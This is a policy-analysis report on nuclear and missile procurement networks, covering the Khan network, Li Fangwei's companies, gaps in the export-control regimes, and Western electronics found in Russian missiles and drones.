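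The officials missed parts made in Turkey, which stayed aboard the ship, and in March 2004 another container of P-2 components from the *BBC China* arrived in Libya. Libya, which had by then renounced its weapons programme, reported the delivery itself. Albright and Hinderstein take the missed parts as a sign that interceptions at sea depend heavily on intelligence that is often incomplete.

The seizure still mattered a great deal because it gave the United States and Britain physical evidence to show Libya, with which they were already negotiating, and Pakistan. They could show it without revealing all their sources, who by then included people inside the network.

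Dutch intelligence began monitoring Khan soon after he joined FDO. American officials, who wanted to learn more, twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for nuclear espionage, but an appeals court overturned the conviction two years later because he had never properly received a summons. He continued to visit the Netherlands in the 1980s, and intelligence officials say the CIA wanted to keep track of his methods and contacts.

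Surveillance yielded information, but for a long time governments did little with it. The United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and waived its nuclear sanctions on the country from 1981 to 1989. By the late 1990s, intelligence agencies had signs that Khan was helping Iran and North Korea. Pakistan usually denied this when American officials complained, and the officials were unwilling or unable to share enough evidence to change its position. Meanwhile, Iran received drawings and later centrifuges. It is hard to know whether arresting Khan in 1975 would have prevented those sales, because Pakistan might have found someone else to run its programme. But the governments that chose to watch and wait failed to detect the switch from buying to selling, which was the most important thing they could have found.

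### Few convictions

In early 2004 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told President Pervez Musharraf that Washington would soon go public with what it knew. Pakistan then took Khan into custody. On 4 February he confessed on television and said he had acted without the government's permission. Musharraf pardoned him within a day and put him under house arrest. Pakistan let foreign investigators submit written questions but not interview him. Khan died in 2021 without standing trial for the sales. The authorities questioned up to 25 employees of his laboratory and prosecuted none of them.

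Courts in other countries did a little more. Breivik and Toft counted about fifteen people charged in eight countries by early 2007, with sentences ranging from fines to seven years in prison. Four executives of the Japanese manufacturer Mitutoyo had pleaded guilty to illegally exporting equipment to Malaysia. Malaysia detained Tahir but denied other countries access to him.

Prosecution was difficult because many of the individual parts were not on any control list, and suppliers could plausibly say they had not known the purpose. Governments also shared little evidence with one another, possibly to protect intelligence sources, and investigations started slowly, which gave participants time to destroy documents. The affair did more to change the rules, through Resolution 1540 and reforms in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, than to punish the people involved.

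### Li Fangwei's companies

Li's alleged business was simpler than Khan's. Khan sold Libya an entire plant and the training to go with it, whereas prosecutors say Li sold inputs (gyroscopes, accelerometers, graphite cylinders, high-strength steel and aluminium alloys) to organisations in Iran that already had missile engineers. No court has tried Li on the American charges.

Li's first firm, LIMMT, dates from 1998. After the United States sanctioned it in 2004, American officials began pressing Beijing to act. According to The Diplomat's *Wanted* (2014), Chinese authorities apparently stopped Li in 2008 from registering companies in his own name, and he used the details of his mother and other relatives instead.

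In April 2009 the Manhattan district attorney charged Lee with 118 counts over payments that went through New York banks. An associate in South Africa had triggered the case by mistakenly sending a payment through Citibank, according to *The talented Mr Lee* (Gibson, 2024), a review of a book by four German journalists. A federal indictment followed in April 2014. The US government seized nearly $7 million from his front companies and offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. RFE/RL reported that China's foreign ministry rejected the charges and objected to the United States using US law against Chinese companies and individuals.

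Company names made these measures harder to apply. The 2014 indictment listed 26 company names, and the United States sanctioned eight "entities" linked to Li at the same time. King's College London's *Wanted* (2014) explains that Project Alpha checked the eight against Chinese company databases and found that they were probably only four companies. One, Sinotech Dalian, owned a graphite factory outside Dalian. Project Alpha's *The great takedown* (2014) reports that Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace, removed the company only in November, seven months after the sanctions.

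Project Alpha investigated Li again four years later, using Chinese court records, company registries and trade data. *Karl Lee, where is he now?* (Liu, 2018) concluded that Li was almost certainly still active in Dalian and that his network was in its fourth version. The registered officers and owners kept changing, but the core people, the companies' Chinese names and the factory stayed the same. Relatives worked as sales representatives, lawyers and shareholders. One registered shareholder was a dead woman, probably Li's mother. A foreign bank checking an English company name against a sanctions list could easily have missed all this.

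Liu also found that the network had sued Chinese companies in China's courts for refusing to complete sales to it. It brought the lawsuits in 2015 and 2016, around the time it was losing money to American seizures. Some companies had refused because they feared the goods would end up in a weapons programme, and in other cases local export-control authorities had intervened. The network tried to use commercial law to force the sales through, and then claimed damages for lost profits. So some Chinese officials and companies did try to stop Li, but they evidently could not count on support from above. In 2018, a local authority ordered Sinotech to cease operations, citing pollution.

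The US State Department sanctioned Li twelve times between 2010 and May 2019. In 2019 it concluded that his support had helped Iran improve the accuracy, range and lethality of its missiles.

After that he disappeared from view. A German documentary released in 2023 suggests that China imprisoned him in 2019. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) cites as evidence that a brother could not reach him, a neighbour said he was in jail, and American officials who had often spoken about him suddenly stopped. Lawfare's *Can the US Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?* says the documentary suggests he was imprisoned, likely as part of a secret deal between the Chinese and American governments. No official source has confirmed the imprisonment, and Gibson found nothing more definite in 2024.

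Li's associates may have carried on without him. In May 2023 American prosecutors unsealed charges against Xiangjiang Qiao, an alleged Sinotech employee, for a scheme to supply Iran with a dense graphite suitable for rocket nozzles. They say the scheme ran from March 2019 to September 2022. The documentary makers found the factory apparently idle in August 2021, with rusting machinery and overgrown grounds. Krzyzaniak thinks the factory was still active, because a satellite image from that October shows a truck outside the warehouse, company records listed at least eight employees, and Li's younger brother, who owned most of the firm, said it was running.

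The published evidence shows that the network survived, but not that it remained a major supplier. Victoria Cheng (2024), in *Karl Lee Network Procures Controlled Materials for Iran's Ballistic Missile Program*, gives the two payments in the indictment as $6,255 and $8,840, though there may well have been others outside the American banking system.

### Other suppliers in China

China's role predates Li. State-owned companies made most of the important Chinese nuclear and missile exports of the 1980s and early 1990s, according to testimony to a US congressional commission published by Iran Watch, a website of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control. China gave Pakistan the complete design of a tested nuclear weapon and some weapon-grade uranium. In 1994 and 1995 a state-owned company shipped 5,000 ring magnets, which stabilise centrifuges, to Khan's laboratory. The weapon design that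 Libya handed over in 2003 appears to be for a Chinese warhead tested in 1966, so Khan was probably reselling what Pakistan had received as aid.

From the mid-1990s China made a series of non-proliferation commitments, and the trade shifted to private companies selling dual-use items. The testimony describes Beijing's response to these companies as passive at best. One of them, Taihe Electric, had offices in Hong Kong and Chengdu and supplied Pakistani front companies and subsidiaries of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. The United States put it on the Entity List in August 2020.

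American prosecutors have had more success with suppliers who travel. British police arrested Sihai Cheng, a Chinese national, in London, and he received a nine-year sentence in 2016. He had sold thousands of items to an Iranian firm involved in enrichment, including American pressure transducers that he obtained with the help of employees at the manufacturer's Chinese subsidiary. By contrast, prosecutors moved to drop charges against another Chinese trader, Zongcheng Yi, in 2020, apparently because he was unlikely ever to leave China. Prosecutors can wait years for an arrest. Iran Watch's *Iranian national pleads guilty in scheme to smuggle military related technology* (2026) reports that Reza Dindar, who had sent American goods to Iran through China, pleaded guilty in June 2026, almost twelve years after his indictment. Panama had arrested him in 2025.

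Iran has continued to find Chinese suppliers since Li's disappearance. The Wisconsin Project's *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole* (2026) finds that Iran still obtains large volumes of electronic components through shell companies in Hong Kong. The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 1,300 air shipments of dual-use parts went from China to Iran's defence ministry in the first half of 2026. The Journal based its report on Iranian customs data.

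### Rings and hubs

When Khan's sales came to light, many analysts feared a new kind of proliferation that no government could control. In *Proliferation Rings*, Braun and Chyba (2004) warned that developing countries were beginning to trade weapons technology among themselves, outside the reach of the supplier groups. If every member of such a ring can deal with several others, removing one does not stop the rest.

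Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, argued instead that nuclear and missile networks look more like a star, with customers around a hub on which they all depend. A customer with drawings and parts still needs tacit knowledge from people who have made the technology work, and few can provide it. Montgomery pointed out that Iran, North Korea and Libya had not significantly shortened their development times despite outside help. His hubs were states, such as Pakistan, that had assisted others. He recommended pressuring them with a mix of benefits, credible threats and clear red lines, and opposed regime change as a remedy.

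The Khan case mostly supports him. The network spread production over several continents and could replace its workshops, as it showed by setting up SCOPE's operation after Khan lost his post at Kahuta. But the designs, manuals and customers went through Khan and a few associates. Albright and Hinderstein feared that someone would use copies of the manuals to start again. The Independent Institute, discussing a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, noted that some of Khan's associates had escaped the law and might resume business. Yet Salisbury found no comparable network in the two decades after the seizure. One may have gone undetected, though an order for a million parts would be hard to hide for that long.

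It is less clear whether the hub was Khan or the Pakistani state. Khan and the government said he had acted alone. Former officials have contradicted one another, and the former army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, has admitted that Khan told him about a transfer of used centrifuges. Khan could use cargo planes and move goods without customs inspection. Breivik and Toft consider it implausible that nobody senior knew. Either way, the sales stopped when Pakistan came under pressure it could not deflect, much like the pressure Montgomery recommended.

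Iran and North Korea, both customers of Khan's network, continued their enrichment programs after it was shut down. Iran has since developed at least ten centrifuge models, and North Korea has built its own enrichment plant. Both relied heavily on their own purchasing abroad, and researchers still disagree about how much they had needed Khan.

Li's case is harder to classify. If China did imprison him and his associates continued, removing the central figure was not enough, which supports the view that such networks are hard to stop. But the business was not decentralised, since it consisted largely of one family and one factory. The skill of making the graphite presumably stayed with the factory's workers and machines. China could have closed the site at any time, while American prosecutors could reach only its money and its travelling employees. A star-shaped network is therefore easy to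 break only for a government that can reach the hub. The wider Chinese trade with Iran, which involves many small, replaceable companies, is closer to a decentralised network, probably because standard electronics require much less teaching from the seller than centrifuges do.

North Korea is now the most obvious candidate for a new hub. It was Khan's customer but has also been a seller. It helped Syria build a nuclear reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007, and according to Salisbury it supplied nuclear material to Libya through Khan's network. Between 2007 and 2012, front companies in China helped it deliver missile and chemical-weapons equipment to Syria. Salisbury thinks a rogue official would have fewer opportunities in North Korea than Khan had in Pakistan, and that any nuclear sale would probably have the leadership's approval.

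## The gaps in the multilateral regimes

SCOPE, the Malaysian company that machined centrifuge parts for Libya, broke no Malaysian law. Procurement networks often don't need to smuggle, because the supplier groups' rules cover only certain goods, apply only to members and leave every licensing decision to national officials.

The rules have worked best for equipment that has no real use outside the nuclear industry. *Outlawing State-Sponsored Nuclear-Procurement Programs and Pursuing Recovery of Misappropriated Nuclear Goods* (Spector, 2016), a study for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, finds that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group seem to have kept such equipment from Iran and North Korea. (Khan could sell Iran whole centrifuges because Pakistan was outside the group.) Iran and North Korea turned instead to dual-use goods such as carbon fibre, pressure transducers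 and corrosion-resistant valves, which are much harder to control.

### Goods just below the threshold

In 2003 North Korea tried to buy aluminium tubing from Germany that was slightly weaker than the kind on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. German officials concluded that the tubes were for centrifuge casings and refused the export under a catch-all control, according to *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005).

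The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines did not yet include a catch-all, and some members were pressing for one. The group now lists catch-all controls among its dual-use guidelines (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). But a catch-all depends on good intelligence about customers, and Blackford doubts that newer supplier countries have the capacity or the will to gather it. Lowering the threshold would cover the tubing from the German case, but it would also require licences for more civilian trade, and buyers could look for something just below the new limit. There may be no useful threshold for the commercial electronics in missiles and drones.

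### Producers outside the groups

Malaysia's police concluded that the country's nuclear licensing law did not cover SCOPE's parts. They added that Malaysia was not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and that the NPT does not mention centrifuge components. Malaysia had also not joined the Additional Protocol, which widens the IAEA's inspection powers and requires states to report certain exports.

The police said that the protocol would not have covered the parts anyway. Blackford considers this a mistake, because one of the protocol's annexes lists them. Apart from this point, Malaysia could plausibly argue that it had kept all its promises. Malaysia passed a much broader export law in 2010, but other countries can still become suppliers in the same way. Any country with a good machine shop could make some of the parts on the nuclear trigger list.

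Admitting these countries would extend the rules but also add members who could block changes. Some may not want to join. Malaysia, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, had long called the Nuclear Suppliers Group discriminatory. Researchers at the University of Georgia suggested letting countries follow the guidelines first and join once they could enforce them. Harald Müller, a German specialist, had compared such an arrangement to taxation without representation. Some countries have still accepted it. NTI, an American non-profit that tracks weapons programmes, lists Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as recognised "unilateral adherents" to the Missile Technology Control Regime.

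China is the most important producer outside the non-nuclear groups. It applied to all three in the 2000s, but according to SIPRI the applications stalled because members still worried about Chinese proliferation, and China then lost interest. It has agreed to apply the missile regime's guidelines, but Li Fangwei's long career in Dalian suggests that such a promise has little effect unless the government enforces it against its own exporters.

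### Members that judge and enforce differently

Even members with identical control lists can reach different decisions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group tells members to refuse a dual-use sale that carries an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to a weapons programme, but each government decides which risks are unacceptable. Russia helped build Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr while the United States, also a member, objected that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. Blackford notes that governments with weaker intelligence services may never get the information that would persuade them to refuse a sale. Few governments could check on licensed goods after delivery, and as of 2000 only the United States did so regularly.

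Commercial interests also affect these decisions. Since 2017 the United States has proposed relaxing the missile regime's guidelines for some drones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) reports the argument that American manufacturers are losing business to foreign competitors, and the counterargument that the existing standards work and should be kept. In January 2025, according to CM Trade Law's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, President Biden told American agencies to be more flexible in reviewing some of the most sensitive military exports, a change that did not require the other members' agreement.

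Enforcement varies too. South Africa was a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had the Additional Protocol in force, but failed to notice a workshop on its territory making equipment for the Khan network. Prosecutions are rare in much of Europe. *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways*, a doctoral dissertation (Starks, 2024), cites a 2022 European Commission report in which EU members recorded 78 breaches of export-control rules and only seven criminal penalties. Customs officers have other priorities, few judges have experience of such cases, and some countries' laws make the offence hard to prove.

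### Brokers and hubs

Whether an export needs a licence usually depends on its destination, so a network can avoid the requirement by declaring a different destination. Starks describes an American company that sold dual-use electronics to Russian military customers. The electronics needed a licence for Russia but not for Estonia or Finland. The company shipped them to an Estonian firm, which sent them to Russia either directly or through a Finnish firm. Later the American company shipped straight to the Finnish firm. American re-export rules still applied, but customs officers in Estonia or Finland, which both apply EU export controls, had the last chance to stop the goods.

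A broker can make a sale harder to police by arranging it from a third country. The exporting country may be unable to question the broker, and the broker's own country has no shipment to inspect.

Blackford observes that before Resolution 1540, a hub such as the United Arab Emirates had little clear obligation to examine what passed through its ports. The resolution imposes that obligation but sets no detailed standard, so nobody can show that a country's system is inadequate until a shipment it should have stopped gets through.

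Much still gets through the controls. In June 2013 the head of BIS told a Senate committee that the Commerce Department had 749 open enforcement cases. Iran was the final recipient in 300 of them, and much of the work concerned hubs in the Middle East and Southeast Asia. Spector also cites a 2012 American prosecution of a group that had been supplying Iran for nearly four years. The group had arranged more than 1,250 transactions, 599 of them with 63 American companies.

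### Does membership keep illicit goods out?

Starks tested this with 816 documents BIS had released about export violations. They yielded 1,397 "proliferation pathways" between 2007 and 2022, each made up of an item and the route it took from the United States. The Estonian case counts as three. About 70 per cent of the pathways went directly to the final destination. The other 420 went through one or two intermediate countries, and the United Arab Emirates appeared 110 times, far more than any other country.

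Starks then analyses the dual-use cases with an exponential random graph model, which treats countries as points in a network and estimates which characteristics make a link between two of them more likely than chance would predict. A link here is an illegal transfer of American dual-use goods from one country to another, and the model counts how often each one occurred. It covers 100 countries and controls for their wealth, national power, economic globalisation, political systems and distance from one another. It also scores each country from 0 to 4 for its membership of the four main regimes. Starks expected members to appear in fewer illegal transfers, since they should have stricter controls.

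The result depended on how the model handled membership. The version with a single membership effect showed no significant relationship. A second version, which fit the data slightly better, separated receiving illicit goods from sending them. In that version, each additional membership made a country more likely to receive illicit goods (coefficient 0.153, standard error 0.042) but had almost no effect on sending them.

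A country "receives" goods in this model even if they only pass through it. Starks suspects that the result comes from hubs that belong to the regimes, because exports to members attract less scrutiny. That would fit the Estonian case, but the busiest hub, the United Arab Emirates, belongs to none of the regimes. A simpler explanation is that members probably buy more American dual-use goods than other countries do, and the model does not adjust for the volume of legal trade. The study therefore doesn't establish that membership attracts illicit goods, though it also provides no evidence that membership keeps them out.

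The data also cover only detected American cases, and Spector cites a former customs official's guess that as many as 90 per cent of illicit purchases go unnoticed. Many of the documents give vague dates, so the model uses country characteristics from 2008 and omits later changes such as India's entry into three regimes. In the model, more globalised economies were less likely to take part, which counts against the view that networks prefer busy trading centres. Starks suggests that these economies may have better-equipped customs services.

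### Knowledge that crosses no border

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's technology controls would formally cover the centrifuge drawings that Khan took from the Netherlands. But people can acquire this kind of knowledge lawfully at work, long before they pass it on.

Spector cites accounts of the Korean Association of Science and Technology in Japan, whose more than 1,200 members were mostly physicists and engineers working for Japanese research institutes and manufacturers. According to these accounts, the association gave North Korea know-how on missiles, and possibly on uranium enrichment, under direct orders from the ruling party. Its members would not have needed export licences to take their jobs.

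Only 72 of the 1,397 pathways in the American data involved software or technical information rather than goods. The low count probably reflects the difficulty of detecting such transfers more than how much knowledge moves. The MTCR's 35th anniversary statement in 2022 listed intangible transfers among the serious challenges its members discuss.

### No rule against organising the evasion

The rules described so far concern sellers and the countries goods pass through. Spector found that no international rule explicitly forbids a government from setting up a network to defeat other countries' export controls.

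The Security Council sanctioned Iran for failing to comply with nuclear safeguards, and North Korea for its nuclear and missile tests. It also sanctioned individual buyers, but never censured either state for running the procurement networks. The NPT does not specifically address dual-use purchases. The IAEA checks whether a country is using its nuclear facilities for peaceful purposes, and does not penalise it for buying the equipment illegally. Iran could therefore fill its enrichment plant at Natanz with smuggled materials while inspectors monitored it. The plant went from no operating centrifuges in 2002 to 10,000, with another 9,000 ready for use.

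Supplier states have done little more. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines on specifically nuclear goods describe violations that should lead members to consult about penalties, while its dual-use guidelines say only that members will consult as needed. The Proliferation Security Initiative, through which about 100 states cooperate to intercept shipments, does not deal with the governments that ordered them. American law punishes people and companies for helping a weapons programme, even if they broke no export law.

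Resolution 1540 comes closest to filling the gap. Spector argues that because it requires every state to have export controls, it implies a duty to respect other states' controls. Otherwise one state could freely undermine the controls the Security Council had ordered another to build. In the preamble, the Council also calls trafficking in these goods a threat to international peace and security, which is a legal basis for sanctions. But the duty is only implied, and the resolution's focus on non-state actors would give an accused government grounds to dispute it.

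The study proposes that as many international bodies as possible explicitly declare the offence. The Security Council could declare that states must respect one another's controls. The IAEA could demand extra openness about any plant that contains illegally acquired equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could promise a special meeting, and perhaps an embargo, the next time a state is caught. If these bodies could not agree, the twenty or so countries whose controls Iran and North Korea had violated could still make these demands publicly. They could also ask for their goods back and keep an international register of the missing goods.

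The best argument for making illicit buying an offence in itself is that it is often the earliest visible sign of a weapons programme. American intelligence had important evidence of North Korea's enrichment purchases by 2002, eight years before the country showed foreign visitors a finished plant. If the buying itself had been an offence, other governments could have acted on it without first proving what it was for.

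A declaration might not deter anyone. North Korea has withstood much harsher measures than condemnation, though a country at an earlier stage, with trade and a reputation to protect, might take more notice. The proposal also depends on bodies whose members have trouble agreeing. When the Security Council was reviewing Resolution 1540 in 2016, Spector already expected the new text to leave the idea out. Russia has since ended the UN's monitoring of North Korea, which makes a declaration by the Council even less likely.

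### When one member can block the list

Besides using its veto at Wassenaar, Russia has blocked new list entries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime, according to SIPRI. Several major proposals have failed at Wassenaar since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Members had discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductor technology and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). Without an agreed entry, a company could export such items without a licence unless its government had restricted them itself or had reason to use a catch-all control.

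Delays also have causes other than Russia. Negotiations over list entries were often slow before 2022, and Stewart (2023) writes in *Export Controls in an Era of Strategic Competition* that the regimes largely stagnated during the pandemic because members could not easily meet in person. The United States has also become less involved. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

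The groups have nevertheless kept up their existing lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members revised the entries on lasers, cameras, seabed-survey equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The Australia Group updated its lists in June 2026 and discussed the risks of emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2026). The Nuclear Suppliers Group reaffirmed the relevance of its guidelines and lists in 2025, according to a paper by Argentina on the group. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter of its 2026 yearbook, calls the year's list changes incremental. Members can evidently still agree on updates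 to existing controls, but not on how to control the newer technologies that matter most to them.

### Controls among smaller groups

Governments that wanted the blocked controls began adopting them nationally. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden introduced national lists covering certain emerging technologies, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The wording of these lists can differ, so the same machine might need a licence in one EU country but not in another, a problem that common lists were supposed to solve.

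The EU has since found a way to add such controls to its common list. Its regulation lets the European Commission update the list to match commitments that member states have accepted in the regimes. According to the European Commission (2025), the regimes had made few decisions because of Russia's behaviour, but EU members had accepted further commitments. The Commission could then add the items for the whole EU, although Wassenaar as a body had not agreed to them.

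It did the same in September 2026. The Brussels Times reported that the additions included some advanced computing chips, equipment for cleaning silicon wafers, and tools for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chipmaking. The update appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 19 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master*. These controls cover particular products, and there is still no multilateral regime for AI chips.

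Wassenaar's discussions were still useful, because governments adopted controls on items that its experts had already worked on. But states that blocked a proposal can still sell the item, as can countries that never took part. Smaller groups also depend on their members' willingness to cooperate. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan US bill, is intended to extend American restrictions on chipmaking equipment to exports from partner countries. SIPRI cites American observers who expect such an effort to fail unless Washington returns to negotiating with those partners.

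### Replace the regimes or keep them?

Critics see these workarounds as evidence that the regimes are obsolete. According to China-US Focus, Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein's article *CoCom's daughter?* proposes a modern successor to CoCom, the Cold War embargo committee. Stewart has argued for a new multilateral trade review regime. The existing groups were not designed for long-term technological competition with China, and a body that includes Russia is unlikely to agree on controls aimed at Russia. The few countries that make the most advanced equipment could decide faster on their own.

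SIPRI disagrees, pointing out that proposals for replacements have gained little support while the regimes continue to function. A separate SIPRI paper describes the regimes' lists as de facto international standards, and China's behaviour is good evidence of this. China has brought its own control lists closer to those of the regimes since 2020, even though it sponsored three UN resolutions between 2021 and 2024 criticising "undue restrictions" on trade in peaceful technology. The regimes also give members a place to share information about refused sales and suspicious buyers.

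The regimes' successes are easy to overlook because a refused licence is seldom reported. Blackford noted in 2005 that the traditional nuclear suppliers had not exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s. Iran and Libya might not have needed Khan's network if they could have bought such a plant openly.

The two sides are partly arguing about different tasks, controlling new technologies and getting non-members to adopt existing controls. The critics are largely right about new technologies, and with its recent updates the EU has in effect admitted that it can no longer wait for consensus. But the older lists have spread to non-members partly because they apply to every destination. A group formed to restrain China would probably have less influence in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, where the regimes most need help. Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export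 controls* recommends closer coordination among like-minded suppliers and more cooperation with non-members. This seems the better course because it doesn't require anyone to give up the existing lists.

Agreeing control lists faster would leave most of the other gaps open. Thresholds, hubs and uneven enforcement would also be problems for a smaller group, unless its members gave one another some say over their exports, as CoCom's members did. Governments show little sign of wanting this. In June 2026 the Australia Group reiterated that its members keep sovereign control over licensing and enforcement.

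## Commercial electronics in missiles and drones

Much of the electronics in missiles and drones has ordinary civilian uses, whereas export licensing works best on specialised equipment. Cars, routers and factory equipment contain the same kinds of processors, voltage converters and satellite-navigation modules. Manufacturers sell these parts in bulk to distributors, who resell them to wholesalers, online shops and other distributors.

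*Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a study from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, shows how heavily weapons makers rely on commercial electronics. It draws on the work of Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons recovered in war zones. In December 2024, CAR's investigators found a signal relay from an EU company in a North Korean missile, and a month later they traced it to the manufacturer. The company described its efforts to respect sanctions but said it could not control where the relay went, because many civilian industries use the part and the company mass-produces it without serial numbers, sells it through many partners, and loses track of it after resale.

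Officials could check the factory address for the milling machine in the earlier example. But a distributor that buys thousands of voltage converters for stock may not have a customer for them yet, in which case nobody can truthfully name the end user. Encouragingly, Hayes reports that CAR traced hundreds of supply chains to just a handful of large distributors.

Many of these parts need no licence for most destinations. American rules put some of them in a residual category called EAR99, and exporters can ship parts in that category without a licence unless the country is under embargo or the end user or end use is prohibited.

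Small engines are hard to control for a related reason. Since Iran's war with Iraq in the 1980s, Britain has restricted exports of aircraft and drone parts to Iran, including engines and navigation equipment. This restriction applies only to Iran, so many British companies that do no business there treat the parts as uncontrolled. That is legal, but the next buyer may never hear of the restriction, or can plausibly claim not to have.

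### Tracing parts from the wreckage

CAR's teams photograph a recovered weapon, record the markings on its components and enter them in a database. They ask the manufacturers to trace the parts, which can reveal when a company made a component and who first bought it. CAR sent more than 1,500 tracing requests between February 2022 and April 2025, and has documented well over 12,000 components since the full-scale invasion began. The teams see only some of the wreckage, and much of it is damaged, so their percentages are based on a sample.

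A third of the components in Russian missiles and drones carried the marks of American-owned companies, as did 48 per cent of those in Iranian drones and in North Korean missiles. These marks don't prove where a part came from, because many chip companies pay factories in other countries to make their products, and some of the recovered parts are counterfeits. CAR found no evidence that the manufacturers knew about the military use. It also found nothing to support the US commerce secretary's 2022 claim that Russia was stripping dishwashers and refrigerators for missile parts.

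Russian missiles depend less on foreign parts than Russian drones do. About a third of the missile components were Russian, five times the share in the drones. CAR also examined 20 Shahed 136 drones, an Iranian design that Russia now builds too. Of the more than 1,400 components whose brand it could identify, only 15 were Iranian or Russian. CAR also identified more than 290 components in the remains of one North Korean missile, and all of them came from abroad.

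Components' production dates help to show whether a weapons maker is still buying parts or using up old stock. A Shahed drone recovered in April 2023 contained a converter that a Chinese company had made that January. CAR examined a Kh-69, a Russian cruise missile, built between April and June 2024. Only 29 per cent of its components dated 2021 were Russian, compared with 90 per cent of those dated 2023. Russia may have replaced many foreign parts with its own. But the factory may also have been using up older foreign stock, and Russian parts probably reach it sooner than imported ones. Dates from a single missile cannot distinguish between these explanations.

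### Conclusions about the missile regime

Preliminary analysis suggests that very few components in the Shaheds met the technical thresholds of the Missile Technology Control Regime. Hayes thinks there is too little data for firm conclusions about the regime's effectiveness, but judges that it largely works for the few items it covers and is arguably effective at its original task of controlling delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. But cheap attack drones now do some of the work of long-range cruise missiles, and the regime's rules cover them only partly or not at all. Some cannot be recognised as weapons until someone fits the explosive shortly before use.

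Hayes doubts that adding ordinary components to the regime's list would help, even if its members could agree to it. He proposes a wider catch-all control, which would also cover listed items and exporters who had reason to suspect a prohibited use. This would give governments more grounds to act on ordinary parts. But an exporter selling to an established distributor may have no reason to suspect anything, and Hayes concedes that the rule would not cover parts made in countries that did not adopt it.

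### The Common High Priority List

After the invasion, Western governments also began telling companies which ordinary goods Russia's weapons makers most wanted. BIS developed its *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) with the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. The UK government first published its *Common High Priority Items list* (2023) in May 2023. BIS published a version with 38 entries that July, later adding seven more and then five for machine tools, for a total of 50. The list has four tiers, two of them subdivided.

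| Tier | Goods | What distinguishes them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Critical to guided weapons, with no adequate Russian production and few makers worldwide |
| 2 | Other electronics, such as wireless and satellite-navigation equipment | Russia may make some, but prefers Western products |
| 3.A | Further electronics, such as transistors and digital cameras | More suppliers around the world |
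| 3.B | Bearings, optical devices and other components | Mostly mechanical parts used in Russian weapons |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Needed for production rather than for the weapon itself |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | Needed to manufacture advanced weapons |

The list shows companies and officials where to look more carefully. It is not a control list, since other rules already restrict the goods on it. BIS gives priority to the nine entries in Tiers 1 and 2 and applies its most comprehensive controls to them. These entries cover goods that investigators have found in Russian missiles and drones.

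Each entry is a six-digit code from the Harmonized System, which customs services around the world use to classify goods, so banks and investigators can search trade records for sudden changes. The Institute for Financial Integrity's *Navigating the Convergence of Sanctions Evasion, Export Control Evasion, and Money Laundering* (2025) describes it as a warning sign when a customer that received few or no restricted goods before February 2022 began receiving them afterwards.

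These codes are crude, however. One covers all processors and controllers, whether for a missile or a washing machine. McKinney (2023), writing for S&P Global Market Intelligence, advises banks to work out how else shipping papers might describe the goods, because a code or a single keyword is not enough.

CAR tested the list against components from the Kh-69, Shahed drones and North Korean missiles. The list covered more than 90 per cent of the parts, and about 40 per cent of those in the Kh-69 were in Tier 1. This suggests that the list covers the right kinds of goods, but it also covers an enormous amount of legitimate trade. It has less effect on simpler items, because many of their makers are in countries that do not apply it.

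### How far Russia's imports fell

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so researchers can either use unofficial copies of its customs records, which have become less complete since 2023, or add up what other countries report sending to Russia.

The newest figures use the second method. The July 2026 edition of the Kyiv School of Economics Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock 2026) reports that the value of Russia's imports of the 50 priority goods has fallen by more than half for an extended period and has not returned to its pre-war level. The April edition (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock 2026) describes a collapse in early 2022 and a partial recovery later that year, as Chinese deliveries grew. Russia had apparently prepared for the collapse, since its imports of Tier 1 chips from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million a month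 in 2021 to $63 million that December.

Two other studies found a much smaller decline. Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2024) reported that imports of such goods had returned to near their pre-invasion level. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), a study for the French research centre CEPII, compared Russia's purchases of each product in 2021 and 2023. For 73 per cent of the priority products, countries that had not imposed sanctions had fully replaced the lost volume, and the total value had gone up.

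The disagreement is probably due in part to gaps in the data. The Kyiv trackers have no figures for the United Arab Emirates. Risinger and colleagues warn that China and Hong Kong may report less than they send, so their method undercounts what reaches Russia. The true fall may well be smaller than half.

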